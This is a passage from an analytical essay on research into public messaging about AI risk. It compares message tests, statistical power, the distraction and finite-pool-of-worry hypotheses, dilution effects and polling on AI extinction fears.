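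According to the post, participants read about harms from AI, and the Lab then measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

The post does not define the index, but a top score of exactly 100 suggests a relative scale, on which the Lab set the strongest harm at 100 and measured the others against it. The numbers are almost certainly not percentages of people willing to act.

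A relative scale doesn't show how large the differences are. Suppose the text about the environment raised the share of people who signed a petition by seven percentage points and the text about extinction raised it by one. Their index scores would be 100 and 14, because one is about 14 percent of seven. The scores would be the same if the increases were 3.5 points and 0.5, or 35 and five, though a campaigner would make very different decisions in each case.

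More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. This is better evidence of mobilisation than anything in the American test, because signing is an action. But the figure combines all participants, so it doesn't show which harm led people to sign or whether reading any of the texts helped. That would require the signing rates for each text and for people who read none of them. The post also doesn't make clear whether the index includes signatures or only stated willingness.

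The post also reports that anger was the only emotion that distinguished people who acted from people who were only concerned. People were also more likely to act when the harm was happening now and when they were concerned for others. The finding about anger fits Berger and Milkman's result on sharing. But as with Roniger's link between fear and support for regulation, existing distrust of AI companies could explain both the anger and the action.

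The evidence on war is harder to interpret. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that AI-enabled warfare caused more concern than any other risk in recent research by Social Change Lab, and adds that warfare is "therefore the most likely" to prompt protest. If this finding comes from the same experiment, the inference is doubtful, because the harm that worried people most did not rank highest on the index. If it comes from a separate survey, the two results don't conflict, but a survey of concern is still weak evidence about who would join a protest.

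### Why jobs won in one test and the environment in the other

The disagreement about first place is smaller than it looks, because the two tests compared different messages. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test a message about the environment, which came first in Britain, and the Lab did not test one about children and AI companions, which came second in America.

| | Trippenbach and colleagues | Social Change Lab |
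|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,063 Americans | 3,467 British adults |
| Material | Short messages, four at a time | Longer reading about harms |
| Measure | Most and least compelling message | Index of willingness to act |
| Environment | Not included | 100 |
| Jobs | First of six themes | 58 |
| Children | Second of six themes | Not included |
| Relationships | Not a separate theme | 38 |
| Extinction | Last of six themes | 14 |

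Both tests included messages about jobs and extinction, and the jobs messages did better each time. The results are consistent with a single ranking of environment first, then jobs, then extinction, but they don't establish that ranking for either country.

The country may still matter. Trippenbach and colleagues think inflation and living costs made Americans especially sensitive to losing work. But Americans campaign vigorously against data centres, mostly over water, noise and electricity bills, so an environmental message might have done well in the US too. Testing the same texts in both countries would be a better way to settle this.

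Wording is another possible cause. When a short message says that AI threatens jobs, readers can fill in the rest from experience. Fewer people know how a data centre affects a river or a power grid, so they can learn more from a longer text about the environment. They should also learn more from a longer text about extinction, which needs more explanation than any other concern. If extinction came last even after people had spent time reading about it, short messages alone can't explain its low ranking.

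The tests also measured different outcomes. MaxDiff measures which message people find most compelling, while the Lab asked what they would do. The American focus groups suggest why jobs might lead on the first measure and fall behind on the second. People who think they should retrain have no petition to sign, whereas opponents of a planned data centre can contest a particular decision before an authority that can refuse it. In the terms of Witte's fear appeal model, environmental harm may have higher response efficacy, though neither test measured this directly.

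Both tests also treated each concern separately, so they can't show whether a leaflet combining jobs with extinction would do better than one about jobs alone.

### How many people a message test needs

A sample of 3,467 sounds large, but it shrinks quickly when researchers divide it among several texts. Suppose 25 percent of the people who read one text sign a petition. A researcher wants to know whether another text raises this to 30 percent. By the usual standards, she wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if it does not. The number of people she needs in each group is approximately:

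*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two signing rates. The number 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit on false alarms, and 0.84 comes from the 80 percent chance of detection. With signing rates of 0.25 and 0.30, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250 people per group. Comparing just two texts would therefore take about 2,500 people.

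Eight equal groups drawn from 3,467 people would have about 433 members each. If the rate in one group were 25 percent, researchers comparing it with another group could reliably detect only a rise of nearly nine percentage points or more. They might still find a smaller difference to be statistically significant, but they would miss it more often than the usual standard allows.

In its funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, the Lab proposed experiments in the United States and Britain with eight conditions in each and about 1,600 participants. That would have meant at most 200 people per condition, enough to detect only differences of about 13 points or more. The British study had more than twice as many participants as planned, and the number of groups may have changed too. With five groups, for example, each would have had about 693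 people, and the smallest detectable difference would have been just under seven points.

Small groups also make the winner look better than it is. Suppose eight texts all worked equally well, each with a true signing rate of 25 percent and 433 readers. By chance alone, the best group would finish about six points ahead of the worst on average. A researcher who set the winner's score at 100 and ranked the others below it would then be ranking texts that were equally effective.

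Still, the Lab's result wasn't necessarily due to chance. A gap between 100 and 14 may reflect a large difference, and an index that combines several answers can be more precise than a single yes or no. Preregistration also leaves less room to search the results for a striking comparison. Eight texts make 28 pairs, so a researcher who tested them all at the 5 percent level would expect one or two false positives even if all the texts worked equally well. To judge how much of the ranking to trust, readers would need the signing rates and their margins of error as well as the index scores.

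### How much campaign messages usually differ

Evidence from elections gives an idea of what to expect from message tests. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 on a commercial testing platform. The experiments covered 617 advertisements from 51 campaigns and had more than 500,000 participants. They had the platform's complete archive, including the tests that found no effect, which researchers often leave unpublished.

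They found small but meaningful differences in how well the advertisements persuaded people. Common theories about persuasive advertising had limited power to predict which ones would be more persuasive. What worked also depended on the context, so a feature that helped in one election could be of little use in another.

Most of those advertisements were about candidates whom voters could read about every day, and the differences between messages on a less familiar subject could be larger. Extinction and job loss also differ more than two advertisements for the same candidate. Even so, the archive's results are a reason for caution about the AI tests. If typical differences are small, a study with a few hundred people per text will often miss them or will exaggerate the ones it finds. And if general theories are poor at predicting which messages work best, Trippenbach and colleagues' view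 that the theme matters more than how a message presents it needs evidence from many more than three sentences per theme.

The archive also gives campaigners a reason to keep testing, since they can't reliably guess which advertisement will work best. Hewitt and colleagues point out that testing mainly benefits campaigns with enough money to show the winning advertisement to a large audience.

### Policy messages in Britain and America

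Some message tests compare arguments for rules on AI instead of comparing dangers. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* combined focus groups with a nationally representative survey of 2,774 British adults, plus extra samples of ethnic minority voters and voters in battleground constituencies. It also measured reactions to five policy messages in real time, which shows where in a message people's approval rises or falls.

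Diffusion says it found language that works with supporters of both Reform UK, on the right, and the Greens, on the left, and that politicians in Westminster aren't using it. It also says the public wants companies and politicians to build AI for ordinary people, not to stop it. If so, an extinction message that asks for a halt would have difficulty winning support. But the test compared ways of arguing about policy, so it doesn't show how people would rank extinction against jobs. And, as with the American dial groups, approving of a message while it plays doesn't mean people will act on it.

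Engagious, the consultancy behind those groups, found something similar about policy. In its *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), participants supported six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The proposals included a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis, tighter export controls on AI chips, and more say for citizens over data centres. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for these proposals without convincing anyone that AI could cause a catastrophe. However, participants give up nothing by supporting a proposal in a discussion group, and voters who see no great danger may not mind much if the government never acts.

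The same research shows how an extinction message can fail because of the reason it gives. Engagious first told participants to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. A tester who used only that argument might have concluded that conservatives don't care about catastrophic risk, when they may not trust those three men. Any low score for extinction could have a similar explanation, because it reflects how people respond to a particular argument as well as to the danger itself.

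### Who runs the tests, and Ng's objection

All of these organisations want to influence the debate. Two of the four people who wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete* work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for parts of the public that are receptive to messages about AI risk and likely to take political action. The others work for the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The paper has no funding statement. Trippenbach and colleagues consider the extinction risk real and want to reduce it, so they had no obvious motive to make extinction messages lose. But they first argued at length that such messages fail, then presented the test as validation.

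Social Change Lab wanted evidence that AI safety campaigners and their funders could use immediately. In its Manifund bid, it asked for $52,750 and said it had raised about $240,000 in the previous year for work on AI safety, climate and animal rights. Its funders included the Climate Emergency Fund, the craigslist Charitable Fund and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, but they supported the Lab's work in general, so this doesn't show who paid for the experiment. The Lab's founder had worked with Extinction Rebellion. A sceptic might connect this background with the success of the environmental text. Preregistration and random assignment offer some protection against such bias, but less against the Lab writing one text better than another.

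Diffusion partnered with the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation, on this work, and YouGov conducted the survey. Diffusion says it aims to give the argument about AI and the public "a better map to argue over", but it also recommends what to say.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, objects that this kind of testing is a search for whatever alarms people. On this view, the testers have already decided that they want to restrain AI and are looking for an argument that will win support for it. The public would then hear about whichever fear scored best, whether or not it was the danger that worried the campaigners or the one with the best evidence.

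*From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives the objection some support. Trippenbach and colleagues propose to mobilise people over jobs and children partly because the resulting laws could also reduce catastrophic risk. They explain that vivid cases such as Raine's death lead people to think such events are more common than they may be. They then recommend using such stories to make the issue more salient, "regardless of how common they may be". Someone who cares about accurate public beliefs could fairly object, even if every story is true.

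The reply is that advocates need to know how people understand their messages. Even an accurate warning doesn't inform people who misunderstand or ignore it, and the election archive suggests that experts can't predict which messages will fail in this way. The Lab similarly warns in its bid that without such research, advocates will keep working without evidence about what succeeds. Choosing one true concern over another also isn't deceptive, since a campaigner may sincerely worry about both children and extinction and begin with the one her audience will listen to.

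This reply justifies some tests better than others. If the purpose is to find out what people hear, researchers should test whether participants understand the danger, as the mental models researchers did with radon. MaxDiff and an index of willingness to act give a misleading sentence the same score as an accurate one if people find both equally moving. Campaigners can reduce this problem by deciding which claims are true and important before the test, and using the results only to choose how to explain them.

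## Experiments on whether concerns help or crowd out one another

Campaigners deciding whether to warn about extinction, job losses or harm to children often assume that these concerns compete, so that attention to one reduces attention to the others. Concern about one danger might also increase concern about another. For example, a parent who is alarmed about chatbots might listen more readily to a warning about losing control of AI. Rankings of single messages, such as the one by Trippenbach and colleagues, can't settle this because they measure which message people prefer, not how a message about one danger affects people's views of another.

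### The distraction hypothesis

The distraction hypothesis, that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, had many supporters in 2023. That May, soon after Geoffrey Hinton began warning about AI, Oxford Internet Institute professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) asked people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on today's problems. In June, Nature published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*.

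Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found similar arguments in remarks by the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell and by Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta. Gebru regards talk of extinction as a diversion used by people who invest heavily in AI companies. The hypothesis has therefore appealed to people in the industry, such as Clegg, as well as to its critics.

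The Nature editorial described two ways the harm might happen. In the first, the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens arguments for regulating them. In the second, talk of doomsday lets a small, uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists further versions of the argument, including that companies can appear to call for regulation of future systems while avoiding rules for the ones they already sell, and that they can put off questions about copyright and surveillance.

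These arguments imply separate predictions about readers, newspapers, investors and legislators. For example, a reader could stay as worried about biased software as before while a parliamentary committee spent its whole session on extinction.

Even if some distraction occurs, it isn't necessarily a mistake. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) argues, in reply to the Nature editorial, that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price treats that rate as a crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that could end the species. He argues that the editors could not have been certain enough to dismiss the danger. This is a reason to pay some attention to extinction, but it doesn't determine how much. Price also wants people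 to work on both kinds of risk together, as do Brauner and Chan (2023) in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. Experiments can partly answer whether the public can care about both at once.

### What extinction headlines did to 10,800 readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction hypothesis on readers in three preregistered experiments. They used Prolific to recruit 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

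Participants in three of the groups read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, all on one topic: existential threats from AI, its immediate risks to society, or its benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ between groups in topic but not in writing style.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call capability. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question could mix up how likely an outcome is with how much it would matter, so in the second experiment they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened.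 The third experiment included all three measures.

The table shows how the ratings of people who read the extinction headlines differed from the control group's. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi recorded 69 hypotheses in advance, and the adjusted *p*-values account for the false positives expected from so many tests.

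| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate risks, capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
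| Immediate risks, capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks, impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks, impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If anything, they also made people see AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. Six of the seven results for immediate risks were increases, although only one is clearly distinguishable from chance.

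The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms. The distraction hypothesis predicts such a fall, but this one narrowly missed the 5 percent threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. The larger third experiment found a small difference in the other direction. The average of the two results, weighted by sample size, is a fall of about 0.1 points out of ten. Judging by its unadjusted *p*-value, the third experiment alone is consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction effect on readers is therefore unlikely, but a very small one is possible.

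In every group, participants thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally, even though the end of humanity would be worse than biased decisions or misinformation. Some people may have used the top of the scale for anything serious, so the ratings may be a poor guide to how bad people think extinction would be.

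The article's title, that such narratives "do not distract", is slightly stronger than its results section, which reports no consistent evidence that they distract. Hoes was also more careful than the title in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

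The experiments measured answers given shortly after participants read a few headlines, so they can't show what years of coverage would do. Separate ratings are also a weak test of distraction, because a participant can rate two dangers eight out of ten without choosing between them. In the earlier experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings, which force a choice, and petition signatures, but their article tests the distraction hypothesis using only the ratings.

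### Newsrooms, funders and legislatures

These results don't rule out the distraction hypothesis, because concerns may still crowd one another out in news coverage, foundation funding and legislative time, all of which are limited. An editor could drop an article about biased hiring software to make room for one about extinction, and a survey of readers would not detect it.

Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs of this kind of crowding out and call the claims about it "largely unsupported". They point out that Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems in 2024 but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. He argued that this bill could hold back innovation and overlooked the risks of smaller, specialised models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. The British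 government's AI Safety Summit in 2023 emphasised existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues consider that normal for an international meeting, just as climate summits deal with warming more than air pollution.

They note that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. They think the success of ChatGPT explains this investment better than fear does, and that it explains the fear too. They also cite a 2023 analysis which found that Google searches about AI ethics had held steady or grown, and that organisations working on AI ethics were still being funded.

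This evidence suggests that interest in present harms did not collapse. It is weaker evidence against a smaller loss, because attention to AI as a whole was growing at the time. For example, suppose a legislature holds ten days of hearings on AI, all about present harms. After warnings about extinction, it holds 15 days, with ten still on present harms and five on catastrophe. If the success of ChatGPT would have led to 15 days on present harms anyway, the warnings displaced five of them. If the warnings themselves persuaded the legislature to add the five days, they displaced none.

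To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know what legislators would have done without the warnings, and a list of laws doesn't provide that. The California and White House examples are also a selection rather than a count of bills or hearings. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he had some interest in the answer. But people who say that distraction did happen have the same problem, since they also need to know what would have happened otherwise.

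Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. A developer who worries about bias may want to spend money on cleaning a model's training data, while someone who worries about loss of control may expect this to achieve nothing. The two would then disagree about how to use the same budget even if each took the other's concern seriously.

### Finite worry or finite attention?

The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one risk means worrying less about another. The psychologist Elke Weber developed it in the 1990s to explain why environmental concern rises and falls. Some early findings supported it. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reports that Argentine farmers who had become more concerned about climate change were less concerned about politics, and that studies in Britain and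 the United States linked the recession after 2008 to lower concern about the climate.

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a better test, because it began suddenly and gave almost everyone a new worry within weeks. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, studied the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. This finding qualifies the hypothesis, and Weber, who proposed it, was one of the researchers.

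*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), an early poster from the same project, used about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When a person's worry about COVID-19 rose, their worry about climate change tended to rise too. But when newspapers wrote more about the pandemic, they wrote less about climate change and terrorism. This is direct evidence that one danger can displace another in news coverage, though it is not evidence about AI.

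Newspapers also wrote more about the economy and unemployment during the same periods, presumably because COVID-19 was putting people out of work. A new danger can therefore increase coverage of related subjects while reducing coverage of unrelated ones. Extinction and job loss are both AI risks, so coverage of one could draw attention to the other. They could also compete for space if an editor will print only one AI story that day.

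Other studies found a similar split between attention and worry. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, analysed all the links that Americans shared on Facebook and found that sharing about climate change fell by 80 percent as COVID-19 spread in spring 2020. It recovered briefly during that autumn's wildfires. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, found that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent to 0.064 percent.

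Evensen and colleagues also surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020. The average answer did not change detectably on three of four questions about how serious climate change was. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", it fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55 percent called climate change the bigger threat to the future of the world and 33 percent named COVID-19.

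A third of the 2019 respondents did not take the second survey. Large climate protests also took place between the two surveys and might have offset a fall in concern about climate change. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a permanent worry for many Britons, which newer events no longer displace. Fewer people have worried about AI for that long, so concern about it may be easier to displace.

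War had no such effect in Ukraine. In autumn 2023, Błaszczyk and Dyczek analysed telephone interviews with 2,014 Ukrainians. Among those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56 percent were highly concerned about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44 percent of those who reported relatively little impact. The gap remained after they adjusted for age, sex and region. But they interviewed each person only once, so the gap may exist partly because some people worry more than others about everything.

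Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite a less reassuring survey experiment by Genschel and colleagues, in which Europeans who read a message mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policy less than those whose message was only about the climate. This experiment bears more directly on bundling than the pandemic surveys do, because the researchers put a second danger into the message itself. However, that danger had little to do with climate change, and the people who read about it were not directly affected by it. Błaszczyk and Dyczek also mention that climate concern fell slightly in Norway during the pandemic and rose in several other European countries.

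The studies support a finite pool of attention more than a finite pool of worry. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's results, since they measured something close to worry. The critics in 2023 could more plausibly claim that extinction stories leave people just as concerned about bias but lead them to read and talk about it less. But the pandemic closed schools and dominated the news for months, and AI extinction gets far less attention, so it may crowd out other concerns less.

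### When a weak reason weakens a strong one

The distraction and finite pool hypotheses are about separate messages that reach the same public. Combining two concerns in one message raises another problem, the dilution effect, in which adding weaker reasons to a strong one makes the strong one less persuasive.

The best-known demonstration comes from drug advertising. American advertisements for medicines must list side effects, which often range from serious ones such as stroke to minor ones such as dry mouth. In *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017) tested whether listing the minor side effects changes how people see the serious ones. They made versions of real advertisements that left out some of the minor side effects. For example, they removed dry mouth and headaches from a print advertisement for the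 sleeping pill Lunesta (Fierce Pharma, *Opposite (side) effect?*).

Across six experiments with 3,059 Americans, Sivanathan and Kakkar consistently found that people who saw the full list of a drug's side effects thought it less dangerous than people who saw only the severe ones. This is a mistake in reasoning, because a drug that can cause a stroke and a headache is at least as dangerous as one that can cause only the stroke.

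The mistake makes sense if people average the items on a list instead of adding them up. Suppose a reader rates the danger of a stroke at 9 out of 10 and the danger of a headache at 3. Adding the ratings gives 12, so a list with both seems worse than the stroke alone, but averaging them gives 6, so the list seems milder.

When readers average the reasons in a message, a second reason weaker than the first can still raise their concern, because most readers already have an opinion about AI, and this can enter the average too. Suppose a reader starts with a concern of 2 and gives it the same weight as each new reason. A single reason rated 9 takes her to (2 + 9) / 2 = 5.5. Adding a second reason rated 8 takes her to (2 + 9 + 8) / 3, or about 6.3, while adding one rated 3 takes her to about 4.7. In this model, another reason raises her concern if it is rated higher than the concern she would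 have had without it, and lowers it if it is rated lower.

For AI, which concern is the weak item depends on what the reader is judging. If she is judging how bad the outcome would be, extinction might score 10 and job loss 5, so adding job loss dilutes the warning about extinction. The reverse happens if she is judging how likely the outcome is, since job loss might score 8 and extinction 2. Hoes and Gilardi's participants did think existential risks were less likely than immediate ones. Campaigners who want to protect a message about either concern therefore have some reason to leave the other out.

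The drug experiments don't show that this happens with AI. A list of side effects describes one product, and people form one judgement about it. Readers may not combine job losses and human extinction into one judgement, since Hoes and Gilardi found that people's answers about existential and immediate risks formed two distinct groups.

Readers may also have a sensible reason to discount a padded list of arguments, since adding a weak argument to a strong one may signal that the writer has run out of strong ones. This doesn't apply to side effects, which companies list because the law requires it. Finally, the results concern lists. If a message explains how one harm leads to another, a reader who accepts the explanation may treat it as a single argument, and averaging would then describe her judgment poorly.

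### Why climate policy gained from company

The most encouraging evidence for bundling comes from research on policies. In *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action in the US*, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) asked Americans about policy packages whose contents varied at random. People supported climate policy more when the package also included economic and social measures such as affordable housing, a higher minimum wage or a job guarantee.

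This result is compatible with the drug experiments because participants were doing different tasks. A person who supports a package of policies expects to get everything in it, so the correct way to value the package is to add up the values of its parts. Suppose a voter thinks a climate law would leave her slightly worse off, which she scores at −1, and she values cheaper housing at +3. The package is worth +2 to her, so she supports it. Adding even a minor benefit makes a package a little more attractive.

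A reader deciding whether to believe a message and how much to worry gains nothing by accepting a longer list of dangers, and a doubtful item can lower her trust in the rest. A doubtful item in a policy package matters little to her unless she objects to it. If she does, she may reject the whole package, because she has to accept or reject the measures together.

The voter in the example supports the package more because of the housing, and her view of the climate hasn't changed. Her added support may be enough for someone who wants a law to pass, but it is no evidence that the housing made her more worried about warming or helped her understand it.

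The climate result is therefore a better guide to public support for an AI bill than to the effect of an AI leaflet. A bill that combined protection for children, rights for workers who lose their jobs and limits on the most powerful models might win more support than the limits alone. It doesn't follow that a message listing the dangers behind all three measures would convince more people that AI could escape control.

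### A four-group test for AI

None of the AI message tests by Hoes and Gilardi, Trippenbach and colleagues, or Social Change Lab compared a warning about present problems and a warning about catastrophe, each on its own, with the two combined. Hoes and Gilardi gave each group only one kind of headline. The consultancy Engagious tested a storyline that moved from present problems to catastrophe, but did not report testing each half alone on similar audiences.

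A direct test needs four randomly assigned groups. One reads a neutral text about AI, one reads about job loss, one about extinction, and one about both. The table gives invented rates at which each group might sign a petition for AI regulation.

| Group | Signing rate |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 25% |
| Jobs | 30% |
| Extinction | 27% |
| Jobs and extinction | 27% |

In this example, the jobs text adds five percentage points and the extinction text adds two. If the texts worked independently, the combined text would add seven and reach 32 percent. It reaches only 27 percent, so combining them has cost five points. Statisticians call this difference an interaction:

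interaction = both − jobs − extinction + neutral = 27 − 30 − 27 + 25 = −5

A positive interaction would mean that the concerns strengthen each other. The combined message can still be a good choice if the interaction is negative. If the combined message had reached a signature rate of 31 percent, the interaction would be −1, but the message would still have produced more signatures than any other text.

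Interactions are hard to detect because chance affects all four signing rates. By the same standards as for a comparison of two texts, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the four groups] / (interaction)²

Here *p* is the signing rate in each group. At rates between 25 and 30 percent, the sum is about 0.8. Detecting an interaction of five percentage points then requires 7.84 × 0.8 / 0.0025, or about 2,500 people per group and 10,000 in total. This is nearly as many as in all three of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments combined.

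A campaigner may only want to know whether to mention extinction in a leaflet about jobs. In the invented example, she would compare 27 percent with 30 percent, and detecting a difference that small requires about 3,550 people in each of the two groups.

If researchers join the two single warnings, the combined text will be twice as long, and readers may respond less because they are tired. If they cut each warning in half, the combined text will explain each danger less well. One solution is to add neutral material about AI to the single warnings, so that every group reads the same amount. Researchers should also vary which danger comes first and write several texts on each theme. Listing two dangers might work differently from presenting one as the cause of the other, so testing a version in which job loss leads to loss of control would require a fifth group.

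Participants should also explain in their own words how AI might cause each harm, because a petition alone can't show whether combining concerns confuses people. Researchers who don't know which text each participant read should score the answers. Some questions could ask about remedies, such as whether retraining workers would make it easier to switch off a dangerous AI. Participants who say yes may be treating two separate problems as one. With 2,500 people per group, researchers could detect an interaction of about 0.11 standard deviations in these scores.

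To test whether one concern distracts from another, the researchers could ask every participant to divide a fixed 100 hours of parliamentary time among the dangers of AI. A few weeks later, they could ask participants an open question about what worries them most about AI, to see which danger still comes to mind without a prompt.

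## What opinion surveys show, and how question wording shapes it

Politicians and campaigners usually want to know what people think after everything they have read and heard about AI. Opinion surveys measure this, while an experiment can show how one text affects its readers. By September 2026, most Americans told pollsters they saw some risk of AI destroying humanity. But in surveys since 2023, the share of people who seem to fear this has ranged from 9 to 73 percent, and much of that variation comes from the kind of question asked.

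### The polls of September 2026

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September, within a week of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. It asked about the risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent called it "almost certain", 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, a total of 63 percent. The total was 70 percent among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent among Trump voters.

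Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38 percent of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Another 35 percent were somewhat concerned, bringing the headline figure to 73 percent. A quarter had little or no concern.

Each headline figure depends on which answers the writer counts. A journalist could accurately report that 17, 37 or 63 percent of Politico's sample expected or feared the worst. Politico's margin of error, plus or minus 2.2 percentage points, covers only chance differences in who took part, not the effects of question wording or the choice of which answers to count.

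The two polls also asked for different judgements. Politico asked about the size of the risk, while Quinnipiac asked about worry, which depends on both how likely the outcome is and how bad it would be. One person who gives extinction a 1 percent chance may be very concerned because everyone would die, while another may dismiss the same chance as too small to worry about. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) cites an earlier survey by the same research group that asked Americans for a probability. The most common answer was about 1 percent, but the median was about 15 percent.

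"Could potentially threaten" is also easier to accept than "will destroy", since a threat to survival can be one that people avert in time.

Americans were less sure about the people giving the warnings. In Politico's poll, about half thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe what they say, while 26 percent thought they say it to make their products seem more powerful. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These results are compatible, because people can think executives are sincere and still not trust them with the technology.

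### When rewording matters little

Some changes in wording make little difference to the result. In April 2023, YouGov, a polling company, asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. The question followed one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have made people more anxious. Later that month, YouGov asked a modified version and got similar answers. That November, YouGov (2023) repeated the original question with 1,989 adults and found 18 percent very concerned and 25 percent somewhat concerned, a fall in the total from 46 to 43 percent.

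When YouGov asked about "a technology" instead of AI, 41 percent were concerned that one would end the human race. Logically, this figure should be at least as high as the one for AI, because "a technology" includes AI as well as other threats such as nuclear weapons. It may be lower because naming a particular cause makes the danger easier to imagine. But the surveys had different samples and dates, so opinion may have changed between them.

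### With and without a list

Much larger differences appear when people have to think of the danger themselves. In the summer of 2024, Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They estimate that 9 percent of Britons would name AI, counting anyone who wrote "robots". Climate change came first with 58 percent, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42 percent and pandemics with 37 percent. Asteroids and other cosmic events had 25 percent.

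In 2023 YouGov showed Britons a list of possible causes and let them choose up to three. Seventeen percent chose robots or AI, nearly twice the share who later gave that answer without a list. The list had the opposite effect on climate change, which 38 percent chose, a smaller share than later named it without a list.

The results differ partly because people gave different numbers of answers. Elsey and Moss point out that most people seem to have picked two items from YouGov's list, whereas nearly everyone in their own open survey wrote three. Giving fewer answers should have lowered the percentage for most dangers on the list, which makes the higher figure for AI more striking. AI made up roughly 3 percent of answers in the open survey (9 of about 300 per 100 people) and 8.5 percent of choices from the list (17 of about 200).

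Elsey and Moss suggest two reasons why people might choose AI from a list but not name it unprompted. They may not think of AI until they see it on the list, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and its presence on the list makes it respectable. Campaigners would need to know which is true, because more publicity would help with the first problem, while the second might call for well-known people to say openly that they are worried.

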